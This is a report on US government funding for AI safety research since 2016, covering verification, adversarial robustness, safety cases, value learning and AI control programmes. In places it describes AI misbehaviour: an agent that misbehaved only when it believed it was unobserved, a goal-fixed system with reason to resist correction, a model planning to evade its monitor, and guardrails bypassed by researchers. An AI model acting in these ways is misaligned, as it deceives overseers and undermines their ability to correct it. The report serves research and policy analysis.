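1. Describe the parts that learn and explain why they suit the system.
2. State in plain English what it means for the whole system to be safe.
3. Explain why that kind of safety is critical.
4. List the conditions under which the system should be safe.
5. Provide a technique for establishing how far it is safe.
6. Check the technique by rigorous simulation, prototyping and use on actual systems.

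These correspond closely to the system, environment and property that a verifier needs. But NSF accepted statistical evidence from realistic but pessimistic conditions in place of proof, acknowledging that verifying a learned component for every possible input may be "difficult, if not impossible". It also suggested examining a model's internal logic to find behaviour that external tests would miss.

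NSF rejected projects that would make a system safer only by improving its ordinary accuracy. This was sensible, since almost any machine-learning research could otherwise have qualified as safety research. NSF also excluded defence against attackers, which its security programme already covered. That exclusion is harder to justify on technical grounds, because the flaws attackers exploit can also cause accidents.

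Unlike the 2016 solicitation, this one allowed software that doesn't control a physical machine, including models that developers adapt for many uses. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision is an example of this failure.

### The first eleven projects

On 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. Most of the eleven projects it described dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning. Two were about generative AI. Harvard University planned to work on checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on what these systems generate.

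Several projects continued work that DARPA had funded. The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina proposed a "Data-enabled Simplex", named after the design in which a simpler controller takes over from an unreliable one. Princeton University planned a supervisor that would watch a robot's actions and intervene when necessary. The University of Virginia wanted to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make driving software fail, then improve the software so the failures do not recur.

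One of two projects at the University of Pennsylvania had "conformal" in its title, a reference to *conformal prediction*. This statistical method can bound the error of a network that estimates distances from camera pictures. An engineer measures the network's error on 99 pictures it was not trained on and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 1.2 metres, the error on the next picture will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%. The engineer does not need to define which pictures show a car or know how the network works.

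The guarantee assumes that the next picture comes from the same conditions as the 99 test pictures, so it fails if those were all taken in daylight and the next is taken in the dark. An error rate of 5% is also far too high for brakes, and a guarantee of one error in a million would need at least 999,999 test pictures. Conformal prediction makes the specification much easier, but ruling out rare failures still takes a huge amount of data, as it did with RAND's test drives.

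The other Pennsylvania project, with Berkeley, aimed to use what monitors detect during operation to improve the original design. The GRASP Laboratory, Pennsylvania's robotics centre, described this as a feedback loop. Some of the programme's research is still under way, including a project that tests safety-assessment tools on small self-driving cars. NSF and Open Philanthropy support it through an award of up to $400,000 that runs until July 2027.

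### Smaller projects and withheld money

In 2025 NSF merged its cyber-physical systems programme with one on connected communities and moved the combined programme into a general computing solicitation, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*. Dubey and colleagues still listed safe learning and formal methods among its topics. But projects can now get at most $1 million, and NSF discourages them from spending more than $300,000 in any year.

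In 2016 NSF awarded up to $7 million per project, and it reserved its largest awards for problems that a set of smaller projects could not solve. One of these awards funded VeHICaL, which brought together specialists in psychology, control, robotics and verification. A team with $1 million could prove a theorem or build a tool, but would struggle to do all of VeHICaL's work.

In its budget request for 2026, NSF proposed cutting AI spending in its computing directorate from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million, a fall of 17%, even though AI remained one of the agency's top priorities. Congress rejected the deep cuts proposed for NSF as a whole, but the six long-established research directorates, which include computing, still lost 16% of their funding between 2024 and 2026, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. The directorate for turning research into technology gained 46%.

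Much of the new money is for using AI. In a letter to computer scientists, NSF highlighted $100 million for AI institutes in areas such as materials discovery and education. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, while its senior science adviser said that overall research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Safety researchers can apply for some of this money, but they must compete with people who promise new materials or medicines.

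NSF has also spent less on research than Congress intended. It awarded 8,377 grants in the 2025 fiscal year, 21% fewer than before, according to AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineering. Over the following year it withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). These figures don't measure how many safety projects lost funding.

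President Trump asked for $4 billion for NSF for 2027, less than half the $8.75 billion that Congress had provided for 2026. The House bill would provide $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a modest increase instead in November 2026, and that Congress had until 11 December to agree on a figure.

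## How much was spent on safety, and did any of it concern more advanced AI?

The US government spent about $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016, but neither White House report gave a figure for safety research. The programmes with known budgets total between $4.6 million and about $70 million, depending on what counts as safety research, and much of that was planned for later years. These programmes studied cars, drones and other machines of the time. Private donors and companies provided most of the money for research on controlling much more advanced AI, and total spending on that research was roughly $6.6 million in 2016.

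### A total with no line for safety

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts government spending on unclassified research into "AI-related technologies" at about $1.1 billion in 2015, with a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. The main funders were DARPA, NSF, IARPA, the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research. NITRD, the programme that coordinates the government's computing research, released its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the report. The plan gives the same total for 2015 but does not break it down by strategy.

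Officials would have had trouble calculating how much was spent on safety, because agencies budget by programme and one programme often serves several purposes. VeHICaL, for example, modelled drivers' behaviour, designed controls and proved theorems, and someone would have to decide how much of that was safety research. NITRD had no working group on AI to make such decisions. The total also leaves out classified research, which may include some work on autonomous weapons.

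### Between $4.6 million and $70 million

A rough estimate is still possible from the budgets already mentioned.

| What counts as safety research | Programmes | Identified money |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a person and a vehicle can share control safely | VeHICaL | $4.6 million, awarded |
| The same, plus robots that know their limits | VeHICaL; Smart and Autonomous Systems | $21.1 million, of which $16.5 million was only planned |
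| Dependable machines in general | Smart and Autonomous Systems; NSF's 2016 call on cyber-physical systems; the HACMS aircraft project | About $70 million, of which $50.5 million was only planned |

The last row omits VeHICaL because it is already counted under the cyber-physical programme. The row is inflated by the many projects in that programme that had little to do with AI or safety, but it also leaves out DARPA's Explainable AI programme and much else, so $70 million is not an upper limit. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* lists an estimated $194.9 million in 2016 for NSF's work on information and intelligent systems, the category that covers most of NSF's AI research.

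Researchers spent very little of the new NSF money in 2016. Proposals for Smart and Autonomous Systems were not due until 19 December, so researchers can't have spent any of its $16.5 million that year. NSF announced VeHICaL in September, and the team would have spent about $300,000 by the end of the year if it spent at an even rate. The HACMS contract was already running, but its $18 million over four and a half years averages about $4 million a year.

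### What private donors paid for

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending by organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of a superintelligent machine causing a global catastrophe. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and were forecast to spend $10.5 million in 2017. The 2016 figure is about half of one per cent of the government's spending on AI research. More than 50 organisations had a programme by then, but most were tiny. MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows.

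These figures are rough, especially for companies. The estimate assumes that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, so someone who left a non-profit for OpenAI could appear to cost ten times as much for the same work.

Much of the growth came from one donor. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. According to the institute, Elon Musk then committed $10 million, saying he agreed with the leading researchers who had signed it. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports a plan to award $7 million to 37 teams, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the final amount as $6.5 million. Universities spend grants slowly, so AI Impacts assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their grants,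 about $2.4 million, in 2016.

The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). That is about $1.1 million a year, slightly more than NSF gave VeHICaL, which was also led from Berkeley.

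AI Impacts deliberately left out mainstream research on verification and control, so its figures don't show that private donors outspent the government on safety. Its definition would exclude VeHICaL. Yet some of the Future of Life Institute's grants paid for similar work. One went to Carnegie Mellon for faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems. Another went to Oregon State University for research on detecting and explaining anomalies, a year before DARPA asked for explainable AI. The line between the two kinds of funding therefore depended on both what researchers did and what they were worried about.

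### Software that rewrites itself

The research plan briefly addressed more advanced AI. In the last paragraph of Strategy 4, NITRD considered "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers, and called for four lines of research.

- *Self-monitoring.* Part of the system would check that its behaviour still matched its designers' original goals. Somebody has to state those goals precisely, and the system must not be able to rewrite the part that does the checking.
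- *Confinement.* Engineers would keep a system from getting out while they evaluated it. HACMS had shown that a verified kernel can contain hostile software. But evaluators have to look at a system's output, and a clever enough system might use it to mislead them.
- *Value learning.* The system would infer what people want, for example by watching them.
- *Values that provably resist self-modification.* The system would keep its goals however much it changed the rest of its code.

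Value learning can work much like VeHICaL's guesses about other drivers. A robot that repeatedly sees its owner walk around a vase can conclude that the owner probably cares about the vase. But this assumes that people's actions reflect their values. If a dieter kept eating cake, the robot would learn to buy more, even though the dieter wants to eat less.

The last line of research runs into a problem in logic. Suppose an AI changes its code only if it can prove the change is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Let T be the system of proof that both use, and let P be the statement that some action is safe. The AI needs T to prove, for every such P,

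if T proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, states that a proof system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P itself. T therefore cannot prove this for every P, unless T is inconsistent and can prove anything. An AI that reasons in T could trust a successor that used a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

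The Future of Life Institute was already funding work on this problem in 2015. One project aimed to build simple working models of agents that used partial solutions. Another, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, planned systems that would make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supported, without relying on proof. That avoids the logical obstacle but reintroduces the limits of testing, since a change that causes harm only once in a million runs would probably be kept.

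Fixed values help only if the designers got them right. A system that pursues a fixed goal also has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected version would stop pursuing that goal. Under the same grant programme, MIRI was studying "corrigible" agents, which would have no incentive to stop programmers from fixing mistakes in the agents' goals.

### How close did the agencies come?

None of the DARPA, IARPA or NSF programmes described so far aimed to study self-modifying AI, though several included work similar to items on the list. NSF's 2016 call for robots that monitor and repair themselves and the run-time monitors in DARPA's Assured Autonomy both resemble the first item, but they were meant for machines that learn from data or adjust their settings, not for software that redesigns itself. VeHICaL's robots inferred where pedestrians wanted to go, a modest kind of value learning,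 but used this to avoid collisions rather than adopting the pedestrians' goals as their own.

Some federal money also went to researchers interested in these questions. Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA in 2016, though Open Philanthropy did not record what it was for. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy made its own grant without waiting for NSF's decision, partly because such NSF grants are very competitive. Its grant was for research that included value alignment and the long-term stability of values, which are close to the last two lines of the government's plan.

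Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had looked for other funders that spring. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some people in government were interested but seemed to operate "under heavy constraints".

### "At least decades"

Officials who believed the White House's forecast had little reason to hurry. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI, which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The covering letter called such broad intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

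The Council had good reason to be cautious. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most placed General AI about 20 years away, whenever they were made. But the Council also reported that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss, which is as much a reason to distrust confident predictions that General AI is decades away as confident predictions that it is near.

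Its conclusion that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 fits poorly with a survey it cited, in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 can hardly think it very unlikely four years earlier.

Ten years later the forecast looks badly overconfident, although its 20 years are not up. The Council had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that General AI was approaching. One was a single method that could do work previously requiring several. Another was transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models do all of this, and by late 2026 the same models also write software and prove open conjectures in mathematics. The third was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as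 all the routine cleaning of a house. Language models can now do broader, less structured tasks, though housecleaning also takes physical skill.

The paragraph on self-improvement has held up better. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so software is helping to build its own successors, although people still direct the work. Companies also routinely train models on people's ratings of their answers, which is a simple form of value learning. Researchers have made much less progress on provably stable values, partly because a language model has no separate list of values that a proof could refer to.

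### Amusement at Carnegie Mellon

According to the attendee's notes, most people at the 2016 safety workshop did not take the long-term risk seriously. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft amused the audience by calling superintelligence the elephant in the room, and said that scientists would have to engage with the experts who were worried. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute warned that even a slight mismatch between AI and human values could have very bad results, and proposed extending verification to systems that modify themselves. Nobody asked Mallah about it in the panel that followed.

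Speakers had several reasons for their doubts. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. Tom Mitchell, also of Carnegie Mellon, thought that humanity faced more pressing dangers in 2016 and that AI could help with them. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, saying that public fear had led Europe to largely reject them despite their benefits.

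The note-taker suspected that many attendees knew the argument only from newspaper articles about Musk and Stephen Hawking. That may be right, but the note-taker spoke to only about a dozen people from outside the organisations that worked on the risk, and did not ask them directly whether they had read the research.

Written comments to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, were similarly divided. The AAAI reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and thought that successes such as AlphaGo had given people a false idea of what AI could do. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials should not use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. However, the worry was not confined to non-profits. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought General AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

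Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the concern, proposed four topics that researchers could start on immediately: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking and value learning. Scalable oversight and reward hacking are also in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which attendees at the workshop had received well. So the two sides disagreed more about why the research mattered and how urgent it was than about what to study.

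MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because the Council acknowledged the debate and recommended some research on longer-term capabilities. This was a generous reading, since the Council wrote in the same passage that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

### Was near-term work the best preparation?

The Council argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Dario Amodei took a similar view at the workshop, describing the long-term concerns as extreme versions of accident risk and saying it was too early to work on them directly.

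The best reason to start with existing systems is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. They can test a remedy for reward hacking on a game-playing program, but in 2016 nobody could test one on a superintelligence. One Future of Life Institute grantee argued that people are also better at answering near-term questions, and that others can take up distant problems later, whereas near-term work has to happen soon or not at all. TrojAI partly supports starting with existing systems. Its researchers learned to find backdoors in small image classifiers and later found them in language models, although this took a lot of new work.

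But some problems hardly arise in simple systems. A braking controller cannot tell a test track from a road, so its engineers can assume that it behaves the same way on both. That assumption fails for an agent like the one in TrojAI's final report, which misbehaved only when it inferred that it was unobserved. Similarly, a camera network has no goals that would make it resist being switched off. Engineers who study only such systems could become very good at testing without ever encountering a system that behaves differently when tested.

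Waiting also works only if there is enough warning. In remarks that MIRI quoted, President Obama said it was prudent to look for signs of General AI, but he expected later generations "to see it coming and figure it out". Researchers had told the Council that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety research takes as long, it has to begin well before the danger is obvious. The first widely used general-purpose chatbots appeared only about six years after AlphaGo's victory.

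Karnofsky had once thought early technical work would probably be useless, because advanced AI would be built so differently from the systems of the day. That view changed partly because conversations with researchers turned up problems worth studying however long advanced AI took. Karnofsky had also come to believe there was at least a 10% chance within 20 years of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone could accept that estimate and still call such AI unlikely, so the disagreement is over whether a 10% chance is a reason to act, as it surely is for a risk this large.

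The size of the risk may not change which current problems deserve attention, but it does change how much to spend on longer-term ones and how early to start. That weakens the claim that policy should be almost the same whether the risk is large or small. The government could have paid for work on both kinds of problem, since the Future of Life Institute's whole grant round cost about half of one per cent of what the government spent on AI research in a single year.

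## How did these priorities shape later research on AI safety?

The agencies' priorities clearly affected how researchers verify and attack machine-learning systems, but had little effect on how companies align language models. DARPA funded software that researchers still use and people who later worked on the safety of advanced AI. In most cases, though, others were working on the same problems without DARPA funding. In 2026 DARPA and NSF launched a joint programme that includes research on controlling AI agents, but by late November there was no public record of an award.

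Researchers name their funders in their papers, so anyone can check whether an agency paid for a piece of work. It is harder to tell whether the work would have happened anyway. The best evidence is usually whether other people did similar work at about the same time with other funding.

### Verification becomes a contest

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020. Teams submit programs that have a limited time to either prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. DARPA's summary of Assured Autonomy lists a competition of this kind among the programme's outputs. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, whose group had DARPA funding for network verification, helped found VNN-COMP and was still an organiser in 2026.

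The scoring rewards caution. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. If a program's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of

10p − 150(1 − p)

points, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%.

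Rounding errors, which had made Reluplex's proofs less than fully reliable, still caused problems. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output then fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the program kept its points, but its answer did not count against a rival's proof.

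The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 were still among the test problems, alongside much larger image classifiers. But Marabou, the verifier with the closest ties to DARPA, was not among the 13 entrants. Teams led by American universities wrote six of the programs, and another six came from Australia, Britain, France, Germany and India. A team led by the University of Illinois won with α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds quickly on graphics chips and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

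Network verification would probably have grown without DARPA, because so many teams elsewhere were working on it. The agency made more difference by getting verifiers, simulators, monitors and assurance cases to work together on real vehicles, which few university groups could have arranged. Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) describes this combination, which engineers can try through a website. Ladner and colleagues call network verification itself an open problem "despite significant efforts".

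### Standards for aircraft and cars

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began joint work on certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study with Collins Aerospace, whose monitors had kept Boeing's test plane on the runway. The study examined a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers can write useful requirements for such a network and check them with formal methods because its inputs are measurements, not pictures. One such requirement is that a small change in a sensor reading must never cause a large change in the estimate.

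The European agency had already published a report on assuring neural networks with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020, so Collins brought its experience from a DARPA programme to an existing regulatory effort.

For driverless cars, the nearest equivalent is UL 4600, a 2020 standard. The developer writes a safety case and an independent assessor checks it. The standard lists hazards that the case must address but does not require a particular technique or number of test miles. Its main author was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who had founded a company with Mike Wagner, a speaker at the 2016 workshop.

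UL 4600 has a lot in common with what Neema wanted for Assured Autonomy, but both drew on the much older practice of writing safety cases. Nuclear engineers were already writing them in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every British offshore installation submit one.

### Safety cases for frontier models

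Safety cases have since spread to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Other safeguards would stop it.
- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Later that year Britain's AI Safety Institute and outside researchers published a template for the first argument, applied to cyber-attacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for each, and presents evidence that the model fails them.

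Suppose the conclusion holds only if the tests cover the attacks that matter, the model performed as well as it could on them, and nobody can make it much more capable by adding tools. If each condition has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as much as 15%. The second condition is new, since Boeing's taxiing network might fail a test but would not do so deliberately. The argument also no longer works once a model is capable enough to pass the tests, and the developer then needs one of the other three arguments.

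DARPA can claim a small influence on the use of safety cases for frontier AI. It funded work on Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building safety cases. Researchers later used it to study how much confidence a safety case for frontier AI deserves. However, the use of safety cases in this field developed mainly through British safety engineering and Britain's AI institute.

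### What companies and private donors developed

Company laboratories developed the method that did most to make language models usable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, showed how to train a program on people's judgements instead of a reward formula. Amodei and Christiano had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the method partly addressed the problem of scalable oversight described in that paper.

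A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score, r₁ and r₂, so that the probability of the person choosing the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The program then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to describe with a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

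In 2009, Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin trained programs on a person's approval, in a laboratory that received NSF and DARPA funding. But the agencies' 2016 programmes did not produce the method that companies now use, and most of the alignment research that followed was done at companies, or at non-profits and universities with private donors.

Research outside government sometimes shaped federal priorities instead. In 2023 Redwood Research, a non-profit supported by Open Philanthropy, published work on "AI control". In its approach, a strong model that might be trying to deceive its users writes code, a weaker but trusted model looks for anything suspicious, and people check a few of the worst cases. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple component monitors a powerful one, but DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had not considered a powerful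 component that plans how to evade its monitor. In 2025 the White House made AI control a federal research priority.

DARPA's XAI programme helped fund David Bau's interpretability research at MIT, where he worked on labelling the neurons of image networks. He now leads a $9 million NSF project that gives researchers access to the internals of large language models.

### Later research plans and GARD

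The White House revised the 2016 research plan twice, in 2019 and 2023, without attaching a budget either time. According to the National Science and Technology Council, universities, companies and non-profits said for the 2019 update that every part of the original was still relevant, but they wanted more attention to making AI trustworthy. Both updates kept the safety strategy, the first under President Trump and the second under President Biden, despite the changes of party. In 2023 the Council also named existential risk from general AI as a long-term concern.

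DARPA's next large effort on a topic from Strategy 4 was about adversarial examples. In February 2019 it issued a solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, for theory, algorithms and better ways to evaluate defences. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that would work against broad categories of attack.

Evaluation was a serious problem because researchers kept publishing defences that others quickly broke. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the pattern. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference appeared to work only because they hid the information that standard attacks rely on. A later study broke all 13 defences it examined.

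A simple example is a defence that rounds the brightness of each pixel before the network processes it. An attacker normally works out which tiny change to each pixel would most increase the network's error. With rounding, a tiny change usually has no effect, so this method fails, even though a slightly larger change would still fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can work out the changes as if there were no rounding, then apply them to the image. A researcher who tries only the standard attack will wrongly conclude that the defence works.

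GARD's most lasting results were tools for avoiding this mistake. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed for trying defences against known attacks and checking whether the results hold when the scenario changes. DARPA's *GARD* also lists photographs for studying adversarial patches on physical objects, and deliberately imperfect defences from Google for researchers to practise on. Another tool, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, already existed at IBM before the programme began. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better".

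The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in its final year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), and some of the tools went to the Pentagon's AI office. The programme may have built state-of-the-art defences, as Turek said, but even the best defences were still poor. By May 2026, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defence combined provable guarantees with practical robustness on large systems.

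### How much a provable defence guarantees

Randomised smoothing, the best-known defence with a proof, shows why. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The answer is whichever label comes up most often. If that label has a probability p of more than one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then nobody can change the answer by altering the picture by less than

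R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the length of the alteration, which means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

If σ = 0.25, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, then R is about 0.58. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if an attacker spreads the change evenly, the proof covers only 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015 per value. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so this is less than half a step. The attacker could change every value by one full step, which nobody would notice, and the proof would no longer apply.

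Adding more noise increases R but makes the classifier less accurate. The proof is correct and works on large networks, which is an achievement, but it does not cover every change a person would call small.

Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, said in 2023 that DARPA-funded researchers had completely bypassed language models' safety guardrails, and that such models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend" (The Washington Times, 2023).

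### Battlefield attacks and mathematical guarantees

Most attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where the attacker knew how the model worked and controlled its data. In battle, an enemy would have to fool a moving drone through smoke, without a copy of its software. In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a red team that attacks the military's own AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to do real harm. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

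SABER applies the approach of the HACMS helicopter trials to machine learning, but its red team has no verified software to attack. It should therefore show how vulnerable the vehicles are without making them safer. That is still worth knowing, because DARPA's *SABER* calls the operational risks "largely unknown".

Other programmes continued the search for guarantees. AI Quantified, which DARPA (2024) announced under the mathematician Patrick Shafto, aims to establish what an AI system can do, and when and why it will fail. A model that answers a test question correctly may fail when someone rewords it, so DARPA's *AIQ* calls for mathematics that predicts how far a result will generalise. DARPA also gave the University of Maryland and New York University $1.8 million to develop benchmarks for language models, according to University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M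 DARPA Award*.

DARPA's CLARA programme, which opened for proposals in February 2026, returns to logic. Companies usually train a language model first and add a reasoning program afterwards, which DARPA's *CLARA* says gives weak assurance. DARPA wants researchers to build learning and logical reasoning together, so that a system's conclusions come with proofs a person can follow. Launchbury had hoped for something similar from the third wave. Such a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a premise that a network derived from a photograph, for example, can still be wrong.

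### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as partners. The 2016 plan had already included interpretability (explanation) and adversarial robustness (defence against attack). Control now covered AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and can use other software.

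DARPA's AI Forge programme began with a workshop in January 2026 that brought together eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. On 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026) announced 15 research challenges. DARPA argued that companies neglect such problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is more convincing for keeping secrets separate in a military network than for controlling agents, which any company selling them needs to do.

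Some of the challenges reflect lessons from earlier programmes. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which gives the full list, warns that automatic explanations can become "fluent but unfaithful narratives", much like the misleading explanations in the XAI studies. DARPA also wants ways to cope with backdoors, because it assumes nobody can guarantee that training data from across the internet are clean. By late November the organisers had added a fourth area, assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of its challenges is to keep justifying trust in a system as conditions change, similar to what Neema called continual assurance in 2017.

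AI Forge pays for short projects. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a 12-month period and a $1.5 million limit for the first round. That is more per year than VeHICaL received, and the limit excludes computing costs. Teams also get access to frontier models, which university researchers often lack. A year is enough time to build and attack a monitor, but it is short for developing a new theory. Only universities and military academies can lead a project, so an organisation like Redwood would have to join as a partner.

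Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's request for information, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* promoted the programme on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use. The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but no winners appear to have been announced. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the government had agreed on what to study and found interested researchers, but had not published any results.

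Researchers did receive money through other channels. In November, New Mexico State University announced that its professors were leading one of ten teams with DARPA grants for AI that people could trust with life-or-death decisions, according to Targeted News Service.

### Could anyone prove that an advanced AI is safe?

Researchers later extended formal verification more ambitiously than any other idea from 2016. In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. These are nearly the same as the environment, property and verifier in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Sanjit Seshia co-wrote both papers, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex,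 co-wrote the later one. These connections are some of the best evidence that the federally funded work on verification influenced thinking about advanced AI.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the government had modelled on DARPA, then committed £59 million to the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. The plan was for experts, with help from AI, to model a system such as an electricity grid and specify what must never happen to it. A powerful AI would then propose ways to run the system, along with proofs that they meet the specification. People would need to trust only the program that checks the proofs.

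Supporters argue that testing cannot rule out a rare disaster, especially when a system may behave differently while being tested. They also expect AI to remove the traditional obstacle, the effort of writing proofs. By 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Critics reply that modelling the physical world is harder than proving things about the model. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can model the world accurately enough for proofs about it to mean much. Proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm people, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body, which biologists are far from having.

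A short calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let q be the greatest chance of harm that the verifier allows, assuming the model is right, and m the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ q + m.

If the proof gives q as one in a million but the chance m that the model omits something important is 1%, the bound is just over 1%. A better proof lowers q but does not change m. The braking controller had the same weakness, since its theorem no longer applied on ice.

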